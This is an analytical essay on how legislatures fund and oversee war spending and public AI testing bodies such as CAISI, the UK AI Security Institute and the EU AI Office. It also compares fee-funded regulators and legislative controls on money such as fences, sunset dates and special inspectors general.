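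That is wrong for fiscal 2010. The volume she counted, the Green Book, is a set of summary tables. The Pentagon's list of that year's documents, *Defense Budget Materials* (Under Secretary of War (Comptroller)), shows it as one of many volumes. The Department of the Navy's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2010 Budget Estimates* (2009) is a separate justification book for the Navy's war request. It explains $1.2 billion of personnel costs line by line, down to $225 a month in hostile fire pay and $3.8 million for the families of sailors who died. The Pentagon's smaller agencies had two volumes of their own, according to *Defense Wide Budget Documentation* (Under Secretary of War (Comptroller)).

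In August 2009 the administration amended its request to add 15,000 soldiers for about $1 billion, which it offset by cutting other war items, including 18 howitzers, according to the Department of Defense's *Budget Amendment to the FY 2010 President's Budget Request* (2009). Officials were making the kind of trade-off that the war budget supposedly let them avoid. Fiscal 2010 was also the first year in which the president's budget included a full year of war funding, according to *FY2010 Defense Budget Analysis* (2009) by CSBA, a Washington defense think tank.

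Bilmes's page figures show only that the Green Book contained little about the wars. A comparable page count of the justification books could still show something about the earlier supplementals, but nobody has published one.

### Debt in place of war taxes

Tax committee hearings dropped because Congress stopped raising taxes to fund wars, which is a simpler explanation than the emergency label. Congress raised taxes for Korea and Vietnam, and it could not do so without those committees. While considering the increases, members also asked whether the government could spend less. In 1951 the chairman of Ways and Means, Robert Doughton, made the budget director account for 80,311 federal vehicles by type. After 2001 Congress cut taxes and borrowed, so the committees had no war tax bill to consider. Bilmes makes this point herself, and it means that half of her table is evidence about borrowing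 and provides little evidence about supplementals or OCO.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, built a general theory on this difference in *Taxing Wars* (2018). Voters notice taxes and mostly ignore debt, so leaders who borrow can fight long wars without much resistance. She argues that Americans became less willing to pay war taxes after 1945 because the wars were limited and they already paid high peacetime taxes for social programs. Kreps concludes that legislators' decisions are no longer linked to the public's financial burden.

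Experiments support part of the claim that funding design caused the loss of scrutiny. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) reports experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom that compared attitudes to wars funded by taxes and by debt. Support was around 15% lower for tax-funded wars, and the effect held across parties and types of conflict, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*. It is plausible that a less attentive public produces a less attentive Congress, but the experiments could not test this because they measured only public opinion.

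Other scholars have found gaps in the theory. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 32* (Rovner, Bilmes and colleagues, 2019), Bilmes objects that Congress passed a 10% surcharge for Vietnam, a distant and limited war, although 75% of the public opposed it. She also thinks Kreps underrates how much cheap credit eased borrowing after 2001. Paul Poast points out that the United States fought small wars without war taxes through much of the nineteenth century. In *Book Review Roundtable* (Tankel), Anthony Dworkin adds that voters turned against the Iraq War in the 2008 election even though they had paid no war tax.

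Causation may also run the other way. Rosella Cappella Zielinski, who studies war finance, told Phenomenal World (2019) that leaders who expect a war to draw criticism choose to pay for it in ways that citizens are less likely to notice. Leaders would then be borrowing because they already knew the war was hard to defend.

Another of Bilmes's counts points to a general loss of interest. The president's Council of Economic Advisers discussed war funding in all three of its annual reports during the Korean War, in four of nine during Vietnam and in one of 15 after 2001. Appropriations procedures don't affect what the council writes about. The wars had also become a smaller part of the government's finances. Defense took 32% of federal spending in the year before the Korean War began, 43% in the year before Vietnam and 16% in the year before Afghanistan.

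This evidence does not show that either the funding vehicle or the borrowing made the wars longer. Congress funded about two-thirds of the Vietnam War through the base budget, taxed the public for it and held dozens of hearings on its cost, yet the war still lasted eight years. Congress used its control of funding to stop the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, but by then most American troops had left.

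### Party control

Legislators have less reason to embarrass a president of their own party, but political scientists disagree about how much this reduces scrutiny. David Mayhew's 1991 study of postwar government found that major investigations of the executive were about as common when one party controlled both branches as when control was divided. Later researchers counted more hearings under divided government, particularly in the House.

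The war record fits both findings. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for most of the Korean War and the first four years of heavy fighting in Vietnam, and those Congresses debated war finance constantly. Party loyalty therefore can't be the main reason for the later lack of debate.

Party control of the House seems to affect how openly members confront war costs. Bilmes lists 41 relevant House Budget Committee hearings between 2002 and 2017. Five have titles that refer to the cost of the wars, Iraq's finances or the OCO request. All five took place when the president's opponents controlled the House, four under Democrats in 2007 and 2008 and one under Republicans in 2014. None of the 20 hearings held when the president's party controlled the House had such a title. This is a small sample, and titles are a crude guide to what members said.

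Funding outside the base budget continued through every change of majority. Democrats who had objected to supplementals in early 2007 kept passing them, and Republicans who attacked OCO in 2014 kept funding it. The evidence supports the weak claim that party control affects how strongly Congress objects, but none of it suggests that divided government brought the money back into the base budget.

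### Legislators who wanted to avoid the choice

During the Korean War, appropriators' scrutiny came before the choice of funding vehicle and determined it. In February 1953 the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, asked a House subcommittee whether to budget for a full year of war or for half a year and request more later. Members told him to put the full year in his regular request. The war's costs had moved into the base budget within about two years of the invasion, and a committee that had turned against supplementals kept them there.

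After 2001, Congress and the executive branch both gained from keeping war money separate. A subcommittee that put war costs into the regular bill would have had to cut something else. A Coast Guard official told Bilmes that his service had to negotiate over its normal budget, but that anything it got from the Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO) account "was just gravy". Ashton Carter, Obama's last defense secretary, called the account a "mechanism of convenience", given how slowly the regular budget process worked.

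Congress could be strict about emergency money. The Commerce Department sought emergency funds for the 2010 Census, which the Constitution requires every ten years and whose costs peaked during a financial crisis. Congress allowed about $200 million in emergency funds toward a final cost of $12.3 billion. The emergency label was available for both the census and the wars, but the census had fewer powerful supporters. The label could reduce scrutiny only if a majority in Congress wanted to use it.

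Even so, the funding vehicle had effects of its own. The best evidence is a comparison within the Pentagon, because its base budget and its war budget faced the same Congresses and presidents and relied on the same borrowing. Requests for the base budget went through four phases, in which officials planned, compared options, wrote the budget and carried it out. War requests skipped the first two and entered at the budget stage, where officials asked for much less documentation. Glenn Fine, then the department's acting inspector general, thought the regular process would be the better model, but said the military would still take the money any way it could get it.

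Bilmes also cites a 2011 analysis by Aaron Martin, who found that the Pentagon had used war money to obtain hundreds of billions of dollars of items that Congress had previously rejected. Some of these items may have become more urgent once the fighting began. But if an item fails in one bill and passes in another, the type of bill probably affected the outcome.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with former officials and analysts, many of them critics of the system. It is still fairly strong evidence for the limited claim that legislators chose the funding vehicle for their own reasons and that, once they had, the money went through fewer checks than it would have in the base budget.

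### Whether closing one vehicle opens another

If legislators choose a funding vehicle to get around an obstacle, closing that vehicle may only lead them to use another. The Trump administration's requests to move money out of the OCO account and then back in followed the spending caps rather than the fighting. This is strong evidence that money shifts between vehicles when the rules make one easier to use.

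It is harder to tell whether the same spending moved to other channels after OCO ended. The timing makes it look that way, since the first Ukraine supplemental followed within months and the reconciliation law in 2025. But some of the money went into the base budget, which gets the closest scrutiny, when the administration moved its remaining war costs there for fiscal 2022. Russia's invasion would also almost certainly have produced emergency requests even if the OCO account had still existed.

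Reconciliation let Republicans act without Democratic votes. Escaping the spending caps can't have been its main purpose, because the latest caps covered only fiscal 2024 and 2025 and the Pentagon planned to use the new money in fiscal 2026. Closing the OCO account did not create the motive to bypass Democrats, so the claim that closing the account caused the later funding vehicles has only weak support.

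Substitution isn't inevitable, either. Congress moved the costs of the Korean and Vietnam wars into the base budget when it had no caps like those of 1990 and 2011 to evade. It did the same with the much smaller costs of peacekeeping in the late 1990s, while caps were in force. Members seem to accept the ordinary process when it can absorb the cost without large cuts elsewhere.

Officials can sometimes increase spending without a new funding vehicle. Congress caps the dollar value of weapons a president may send abroad from American stocks. The Pentagon had been valuing some of the weapons it sent to Ukraine at replacement cost. When it counted them at their lower, depreciated value, it could send $6.2 billion more, and in July 2024 it reported another $2 billion error, according to Bilmes. The legal limit stayed the same, and Congress did not vote on the extra weapons.

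A government could face similar pressure over AI if it barred its AI agencies from using emergency money but kept passing their annual budgets months late. Officials who needed computing power would then have good reason to seek loans, partnerships or a reconciliation bill. A legislature that wants to close off a funding mechanism should therefore first find out what problem it solved for the officials who used it.

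## How AI safety bodies are funded

The public bodies that test AI models have small budgets, and few voters have heard of them. Officials could therefore end one with little opposition, whereas war funding was hard to cut because the sums were large and many people depended on them. The best known of these bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office.

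| | CAISI | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $11 million (fiscal 2026) | £60 million (2026–27) | More than 140 staff, no separate budget figure |
| Funding vehicle | Share of an annual appropriation | Share of a department's annual Estimate | Share of the European Commission's budget |
| How long the money lasts | Until spent, but new money needs a yearly vote | One year, within a plan to 2029–30 | One year, within a seven-year EU budget |
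| Statute | None, though bills are pending | None | The EU's AI Act assigns its work |
| Who can cut it | Congress or the Commerce Department | Ministers | The Commission, or EU governments and Parliament in the yearly budget |

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus toward national security risks and foreign models. Congress did not vote on either step, because no law had created the center or defined its job.

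President Trump signed NIST's fiscal 2026 funding into law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In the law's explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the center, which tests frontier models. NIST could therefore spend much less than $10 million on the center and still follow the statement.

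The administration wants the center to grow. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $11 million as the center's existing base and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. This is the only increase in a request that would cut NIST's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added, but quantum research would also lose about a third of its funding.

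The submission shows what an annual request can reveal. Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. With the increase, the center would hire for 34 positions and publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. By 2029 it would publish twelve instead of five. A committee can check those numbers a year later, though it can learn little about the quality of the tests from the number of reports. The submission also lists salaries, including $169,279 for a senior AI research scientist, a fraction of the pay at the companies whose models the center tests.

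In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the proposed total as $28 million. The extra million probably comes from inflation. The slides measure growth in NIST's AI spending from the $56 million Congress provided for 2026, while the submission starts from an inflation-adjusted $56.9 million.

Money in this account doesn't expire, and NIST has not always spent it quickly. In fiscal 2025 it received $51 million for AI and committed $38.2 million. It had 81 AI positions but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. The leftover money gives the center some protection if Congress passes a budget late, but it also gives skeptical appropriators an easy reason to refuse an increase.

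The increase is on hold for now. Funding for science agencies in fiscal 2027 is unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under the current stopgap law, CAISI has to test new models with last year's budget.

The center has support despite the delay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, a coalition asked House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the center's assignments far exceed its resources. According to IFP, the government has so few experts that briefings for policymakers are infrequent and "sanitized". Nobody has the staff to answer questions such as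 whether AI systems already running on classified networks have exploitable flaws.

### How a small program can disappear

CAISI has no separate line in the appropriations law. It shares NIST's $56 million for AI, which is part of a $1.25 billion research account. A future NIST director could close the center by moving its staff and money to other AI work. The annual spending law for Commerce usually requires an agency to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before it eliminates a program or reorganizes an office. This gives a few members of Congress a chance to object, but the change doesn't need a vote. The law on impoundment would not apply because the director would not have to withhold any money.

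By contrast, House appropriators rejected the administration's proposal, in the same budget request, to end all $175 million of federal funding for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers. Their draft restored the full amount. The program has its own budget line, a statute dating from 1988 and centers in all fifty states, so members of Congress who let it end will hear from factory owners they represent. CAISI has no such customers, and its work would benefit the public mainly by preventing accidents.

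In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the center in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than the administration had requested for the first year. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. A Senate Commerce Committee bill would also establish the center in law.

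A statute establishing the center would help protect it, because abolishing it would take another law. But the statute would not guarantee funding, and a center with a permanent legal mandate and a $2 million budget would not test many models.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to research plans DSIT published in 2025, the institute had £66 million in 2025–26 and will get £60 million in each of the next four years. That is about $80 million a year, roughly seven times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI.

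The plans were the department's first multi-year research budget since 2022. In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the Campaign for Science and Engineering welcomed the security they offer. With a multi-year budget, a team that recruits from AI companies can promise people more than a year's work. But ministers set the plan, and no law fixes the amount. Parliament still votes the money every year, in one Estimate for the whole department. In its memorandum on the 2026–27 Estimate, DSIT warns that allocations may change during the year and that ministers decide where unspent money goes. Even if ministers keep to the plan, a flat £60 million would lose about 6% of its value by 2029–30 at 2% inflation.

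The institute is legally part of the department. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make it an arm's-length body. It was still a directorate, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it, when the 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million over four years. A minister who disliked its findings could cut its budget without asking Parliament, and members would probably learn of the cut from a footnote in the next plan.

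### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, as part of its digital department. The office reportedly started with €46.5 million moved from existing budget lines. Outsiders can't track its budget from year to year, so the best measure of its size is its staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. An earlier count on the Commission's website was more than 125, in six units that also promote AI in health care and robotics.

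Virkkunen was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP who asked whether the EU had the expertise to enforce its rules after revelations about Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model line. His question is the European version of a budget hearing. MEPs can ask how many people work on advanced models, but they cannot vote on a separate budget for that staff.

The AI Office nonetheless has the strongest legal position of the three bodies. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models and requires it to use the AI Office to do so. The Commission could shrink or reorganize the office, but the duty would remain until the member states and Parliament changed the law. The act also lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it and fine a company that refuses, which the American and British bodies cannot do.

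### Money and access from the companies under test

CAISI and the UK institute rely mostly on companies' permission to test models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and the House bill would keep the arrangement voluntary, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The arrangement saves the public a good deal of money, since intensive testing of a frontier model can use a lot of computing. But the company chooses which version to share, when, and for how long. It may also be able to see the testers' questions, because the tests run on its computers. Testers who fear losing access have a reason to soften their criticism.

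I would not call every contribution from industry a bribe, and most are useful.

In July 2025 the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under control, with contributions from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund gave researchers money they would not otherwise have had, but it also made the institute a partner of a company whose models it evaluates. The US Commerce Department has legal authority to accept gifts.

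Some AI companies also signed an earlier letter asking Congress for more money for NIST, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that organized it. The companies may simply want competent testers, but they may also prefer a voluntary center to a regulator.

Transfers from other agencies create a milder form of the same dependence. In 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems, gave $10 million to the center's predecessor, about as much as Congress had set aside for it that year. The fund's managers do not answer to the subcommittee that oversees NIST, and they were not obliged to fund it again.

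### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

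Constantin reported that the White House met its August 1 deadline for the framework but would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House still had not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued.

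The suit seemed to be working at first, when the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the speed but thought the pages revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things: the framework itself, the terms on which companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all of it.

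On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office provided an index describing each record. The index lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

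The government withheld that document under three exemptions, for classified information, material protected by another statute, and privileged internal discussion. Details of how officials test a model for weapons knowledge may well deserve secrecy. The reasons for withholding the partners' names or the legal basis are less clear, and a finished framework that companies are supposed to follow does not seem to be internal discussion.

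The secrecy also affects the budget, because the public cannot tell which agency does the testing, how many models it expects to test or whose appropriation funds it. An appropriator deciding between $11 million and $27 million for CAISI would want to know this, and may have learned some of it in private. Some senators want a more open arrangement. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for a law that would include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have also pressed the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, in a letter to Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on superintelligence (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell,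 Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

### Fees and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Some regulators charge the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, is required by law to recover nearly all of its budget in fees, apart from certain excluded activities. Companies pay by the hour for reviews and inspections, and annual fees cover most of the rest. The annual fee for an operating reactor is about $5 million.

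Congress still appropriates the commission's budget every year, and the fees then offset most of the cost to the Treasury. If Congress cuts the budget by $10 million, the fees fall by about the same amount, so the cut does little to reduce the deficit. Members looking for savings therefore have little reason to cut the commission's budget, but they keep the hearings, the budget justification and the annual vote.

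Companies that pay a regulator's fees have a reason to want it to be smaller. In 2024, after companies applying to build advanced reactors complained about the cost of long reviews, Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lower their hourly charges. Fees also don't protect a regulator from the president. In June 2025 Trump fired commissioner Christopher Hanson, a month after ordering the commission to license reactors faster.

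### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress went further in 2010 when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. The director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must transfer that sum from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. The cap was originally 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The bureau does not need an annual appropriation and can keep what it doesn't spend.

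A trade group for payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding violated the Constitution's rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7 to 2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source for designated purposes, and that the 2010 act creating the bureau met that definition.

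Thomas relied largely on history. The first Congresses often appropriated sums "not exceeding" a limit and left the exact amount to officials, and they let the Post Office and the customs service fund themselves from the money they collected. The Constitution limits army appropriations to two years, which implies that others may last longer. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Neil Gorsuch, replied that no earlier agency had combined so many of these features. The bureau sets the amount of its own funding, keeps the money indefinitely and draws it from another body that Congress doesn't fund either. Alito was probably right that the combination was new, but novelty doesn't matter under the majority's test. Under that test, Congress could fund an AI testing body in the same way.

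The bureau's later experience is a warning to anyone who wants to copy the model. Russell Vought, who became its acting director in February 2025 while also running the White House budget office, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That summer, Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% in the reconciliation law. In November 2025, the Justice Department concluded that "combined earnings" means profits. The Fed had been losing money since 2022, so under that reading it had nothing to transfer.

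Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading on December 30, 2025, in a case brought by the bureau's staff union, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million. The funding design had kept the bureau's budget out of appropriators' control for more than a decade, as its designers intended, but it depended on a director who wanted the money. The head of an annually funded agency who refuses to spend its appropriation breaks the law on impoundment, while the director of a bureau that sets its own budget can ask for less.

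### Proposals for a levy on AI developers

In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the £10 million the government had given British regulators to prepare for AI clearly insufficient. It asked ministers to consider a one-off or recurring levy on the industry to supplement or replace public money. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly proposed an industry-funded AI Horizon Fund in 2025, but it would mainly train workers and build infrastructure rather than test models.

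The EU charges large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, up to 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it left the charges in place for up to a year while the Commission fixed the problem. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for companies that make general-purpose models.

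If five developers split the $27 million that the administration wants for CAISI, each would pay $5.4 million, a trivial sum for AI companies and about what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges for one reactor. But if one of the five left the market or sued, a fifth of the budget would be in doubt. The commission spreads its costs over more than ninety reactors, so no single owner's complaint carries much weight.

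A levy also fits badly with voluntary testing, because a company that must pay for each review has a reason to submit fewer models. The charge would therefore have to fall on every large developer, whether or not it took part, and Congress would have to define which developers count as large. CAISI could not charge fees and spend them on its own authority, because agencies generally have to hand fees to the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep the money. NIST has some experience with fees, since it already charges customers to calibrate their instruments.

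Drug companies' fees pay for well over half of the Food and Drug Administration's drug review program, and the law behind them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it should review applications, and critics argue that these negotiations make it too attentive to the companies. As a partial safeguard, the law lets the agency collect fees only if its ordinary appropriation stays above a set minimum, to keep Congress from replacing public money with fees. A similar condition on an AI levy would give both Congress and the companies a reason to keep paying.

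## Controls that legislatures attach to money, and how they have worked

The Food and Drug Administration can collect its industry fees only if Congress maintains the agency's regular appropriation. Legislatures attach such conditions to all kinds of public money, including secret funds and funds that can be spent over several years. Some conditions have changed what officials did, but others led only to a late report or to nothing at all, usually because the agency lost little by ignoring them.

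### Fences

A fence holds money back until a condition is met. A well-documented example came from the dispute over the National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters. On August 12, 1994, Senators Dennis DeConcini and John Warner proposed freezing $50 million of the office's support money until the executive branch finished reviewing the project. Their amendment also capped the cost of the complex at $310 million, according to the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994).

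The reviewers reached their main findings within seven weeks. The building had room for at least 500 more people than the approximately 2,900 due to move in, so the office had to plan for extra occupants. It also agreed to cut at least $8 million from its furniture and equipment budget. These results appear in a joint statement by the Director of Central Intelligence and the deputy defense secretary, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 4299, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994).

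The fence deserves only part of the credit. The two officials had announced the review on August 8, four days before the senators offered their amendment, and the $310 million figure was the office's own latest estimate. The frozen $8 million probably gave officials a reason to finish on time, but it was less than 3% of the project's cost.

A more routine provision of the same law probably mattered more. House and Senate negotiators added a requirement that intelligence agencies clearly identify any construction project costing more than $750,000. Congress had already received an estimate of $195.4 million for the permanent building, but it was in an attachment to a 1990 letter, which Norman Dicks put into the record when defending the office. The listing rule puts the figure in the budget every year, where staff will see it even if they don't suspect a problem, while a fence stops working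 as soon as the agency satisfies it.

Congress has lately fenced money for officials' travel, which it can cut without hurting troops. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. According to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the House bill for fiscal 2027 would fence his travel money again until he certifies that the department is reporting its execute orders, which launch military operations. The Senate version also has many travel restrictions (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Congress is considering the same penalty again a year later, which suggests that the first one did not change the department's habits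 much.

Many fences also let the executive decide whether it has met the condition. The House bill would limit construction of a new battleship until the Navy secretary, whose service wants the ship, certifies that its planned weapons are mature. Other fences can be waived. Congress has tied $320 million of Egypt's $1.3 billion in annual military aid to human rights conditions. The State Department withheld part of that money in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In September 2024 it released the full $320 million by waiving the conditions on $225 million and certifying progress on the other $95 million.

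### Tables, thresholds and notice

Funding tables can control spending only if Congress writes them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft stopgap bill dated December 8, would give an explanatory statement the same effect on how money is divided as one agreed to by House and Senate negotiators. That provision would apply only to the full-year bills for Congress itself and for military construction and veterans. The Pentagon and NIST would stay on stopgap funding until March 19, 2027, so their AI programs would get no new table.

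When a law lacks spending instructions, members of Congress sometimes try to supply them after it has passed. In March 2025, after putting the Pentagon on a full-year stopgap, lawmakers issued guidance on how it should spend the money. *Republicans offer defense spending tips after punting on a budget* (Robertson, 2025) quotes an analyst as saying, "Good luck getting DoD to adhere to this." Later that year, the chairmen of the armed services committees had to explain the reconciliation law by letter because it also lacked instructions. Such guidance comes from a few members, and Congress as a whole does not vote on it.

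For weapons purchases, the threshold above which the Pentagon must report a reprogramming has ranged between $10 million and $20 million for most of the past two decades. The House Appropriations Committee (2025) told the department to keep following reprogramming guidance from a report on the fiscal 2008 bill.

Legislatures' controls on money can work well. In June 2026 the White House wanted to shift $1.5 billion to the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. House members supported the aircraft but not every proposed source of funding. They let the White House use classified Air Force money but blocked it from taking money from the Navy (Novelly 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*).

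Since the Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling, however, a committee's refusal has had no legal force. The Pentagon relied on this in March 2019, when it told Congress that it was moving $1 billion of Army money toward a border barrier. Adam Smith, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, and Pete Visclosky, chair of the defense appropriations subcommittee, both refused, and the department went ahead. It risked the committees' goodwill, with almost no consequences. House appropriators tried to cut its transfer powers sharply, but the final law still left room for a $3.8 billion border transfer the next year.

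Congress can make notice a legal condition of spending instead of relying on goodwill. The December stopgap draft does this for some Energy Department projects at nuclear weapons sites. No money could move under that section unless the energy secretary and the director of the Office of Management and Budget each notified the appropriators at least three days before every use. That would give a chairman time to object in public, though Congress could not pass a law that quickly.

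### Spending plans and release in stages

A legislature can also demand a spending plan before it releases money. For fiscal 2007, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security about $1.2 billion for border fencing and technology, but withheld $950 million until the appropriations committees received and approved a plan. Much of the money was for SBInet, a network of cameras, radar and software that Boeing was building along the Mexican border. GAO reviewed the plan in February 2007 and found that it lacked measurable commitments on what the system would do, by when and at what cost.

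The committees therefore had a clear warning while they still held most of the money, but the program continued. The department cancelled SBInet in January 2011, after spending about $1 billion to cover 53 miles of the Arizona border. The required plan gave members information, but stopping the program would also have taken a majority willing to look soft on border security.

When a legislature releases money in stages, it can decide whether to release more after seeing how the first money was spent. The largest example is the bank rescue of October 2008. Congress let the Treasury use $250 billion of the $700 billion it authorized immediately, and another $100 billion once the president certified a need. The Treasury could use the last $350 billion after the president sent Congress a plan, unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval within 15 days.

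President Bush requested the last stage in January 2009 on behalf of his successor. To win over doubtful senators, Barack Obama's adviser Lawrence Summers promised in writing to spend at least $50 billion on preventing foreclosures. The Senate then voted 52 to 42 against disapproval. The Treasury set aside about $46 billion for housing programs, but four years later it had paid out only a small part.

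The second decision therefore produced a concession but little power to enforce it. The president could also have vetoed a disapproval, whereas if approval had been required, supporters would have had to find a majority.

Agencies can also stage payments by writing milestones into their contracts. But the officials who set the milestones can drop them, as the Commerce Department did in 2025 when it paid out the rest of Intel's grant early in exchange for shares.

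### Sunset dates

A sunset is a date on which a program or power ends unless the legislature renews it. There was a sunset on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times while the public knew nothing about the collection. After Edward Snowden disclosed the collection in 2013, its defenders couldn't preserve it just by blocking reform, because the section was due to expire on June 1, 2015. The section lapsed briefly, and on June 2 the president signed a law that ended the government's bulk collection.

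The sunset was already in place, but it changed the program only after outsiders knew what Congress was renewing. A sunset on a secret AI program would probably have the same limitation.

Congress can also set an end date for an oversight office. It created a special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction in 2004. Two years later, while the office's auditors were embarrassing both the administration and big contractors, Congress passed a large defense bill with a clause that would close the office in October 2007. Several members said they hadn't noticed the clause when they voted for the bill, and Congress reversed it within about two months.

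### Special inspectors general

A special inspector general suits programs that several departments share, because it follows one pot of money through every agency that spends it, while an ordinary inspector general watches one agency. The Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction tracked about $60 billion. By the time it closed in 2013, it had estimated that at least $8 billion had been wasted, and its investigations had led to about 80 convictions and some $190 million in fines, forfeitures and other payments.

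Congress set up the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008, six years after reconstruction funding began. No agency head could cancel its audits. According to its *Final Report* (2025), SIGAR issued nearly 900 reports, helped to convict 171 people, and identified between $26.0 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse in a program of about $145 billion.

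By its own count, SIGAR saved about $4.6 billion, roughly a sixth of the waste it found, but that figure includes potential savings as well as money the government kept or got back. Some of the savings are easy to trace. In 2014, for example, its auditors pointed out that the Afghan air force was underusing its two C-130 cargo planes, and the Pentagon cancelled one of the two it had planned to add, which saved $40 million.

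Agencies carried out 73% of the office's recommendations, but the rate ranged from 86% at the US Agency for International Development to 59% at the Pentagon, which handled most of the money. Four reports described how the Pentagon was paying the salaries of Afghan soldiers who did not exist. It disregarded the recommended fixes for years and overpaid the Afghan government by more than $500 million.

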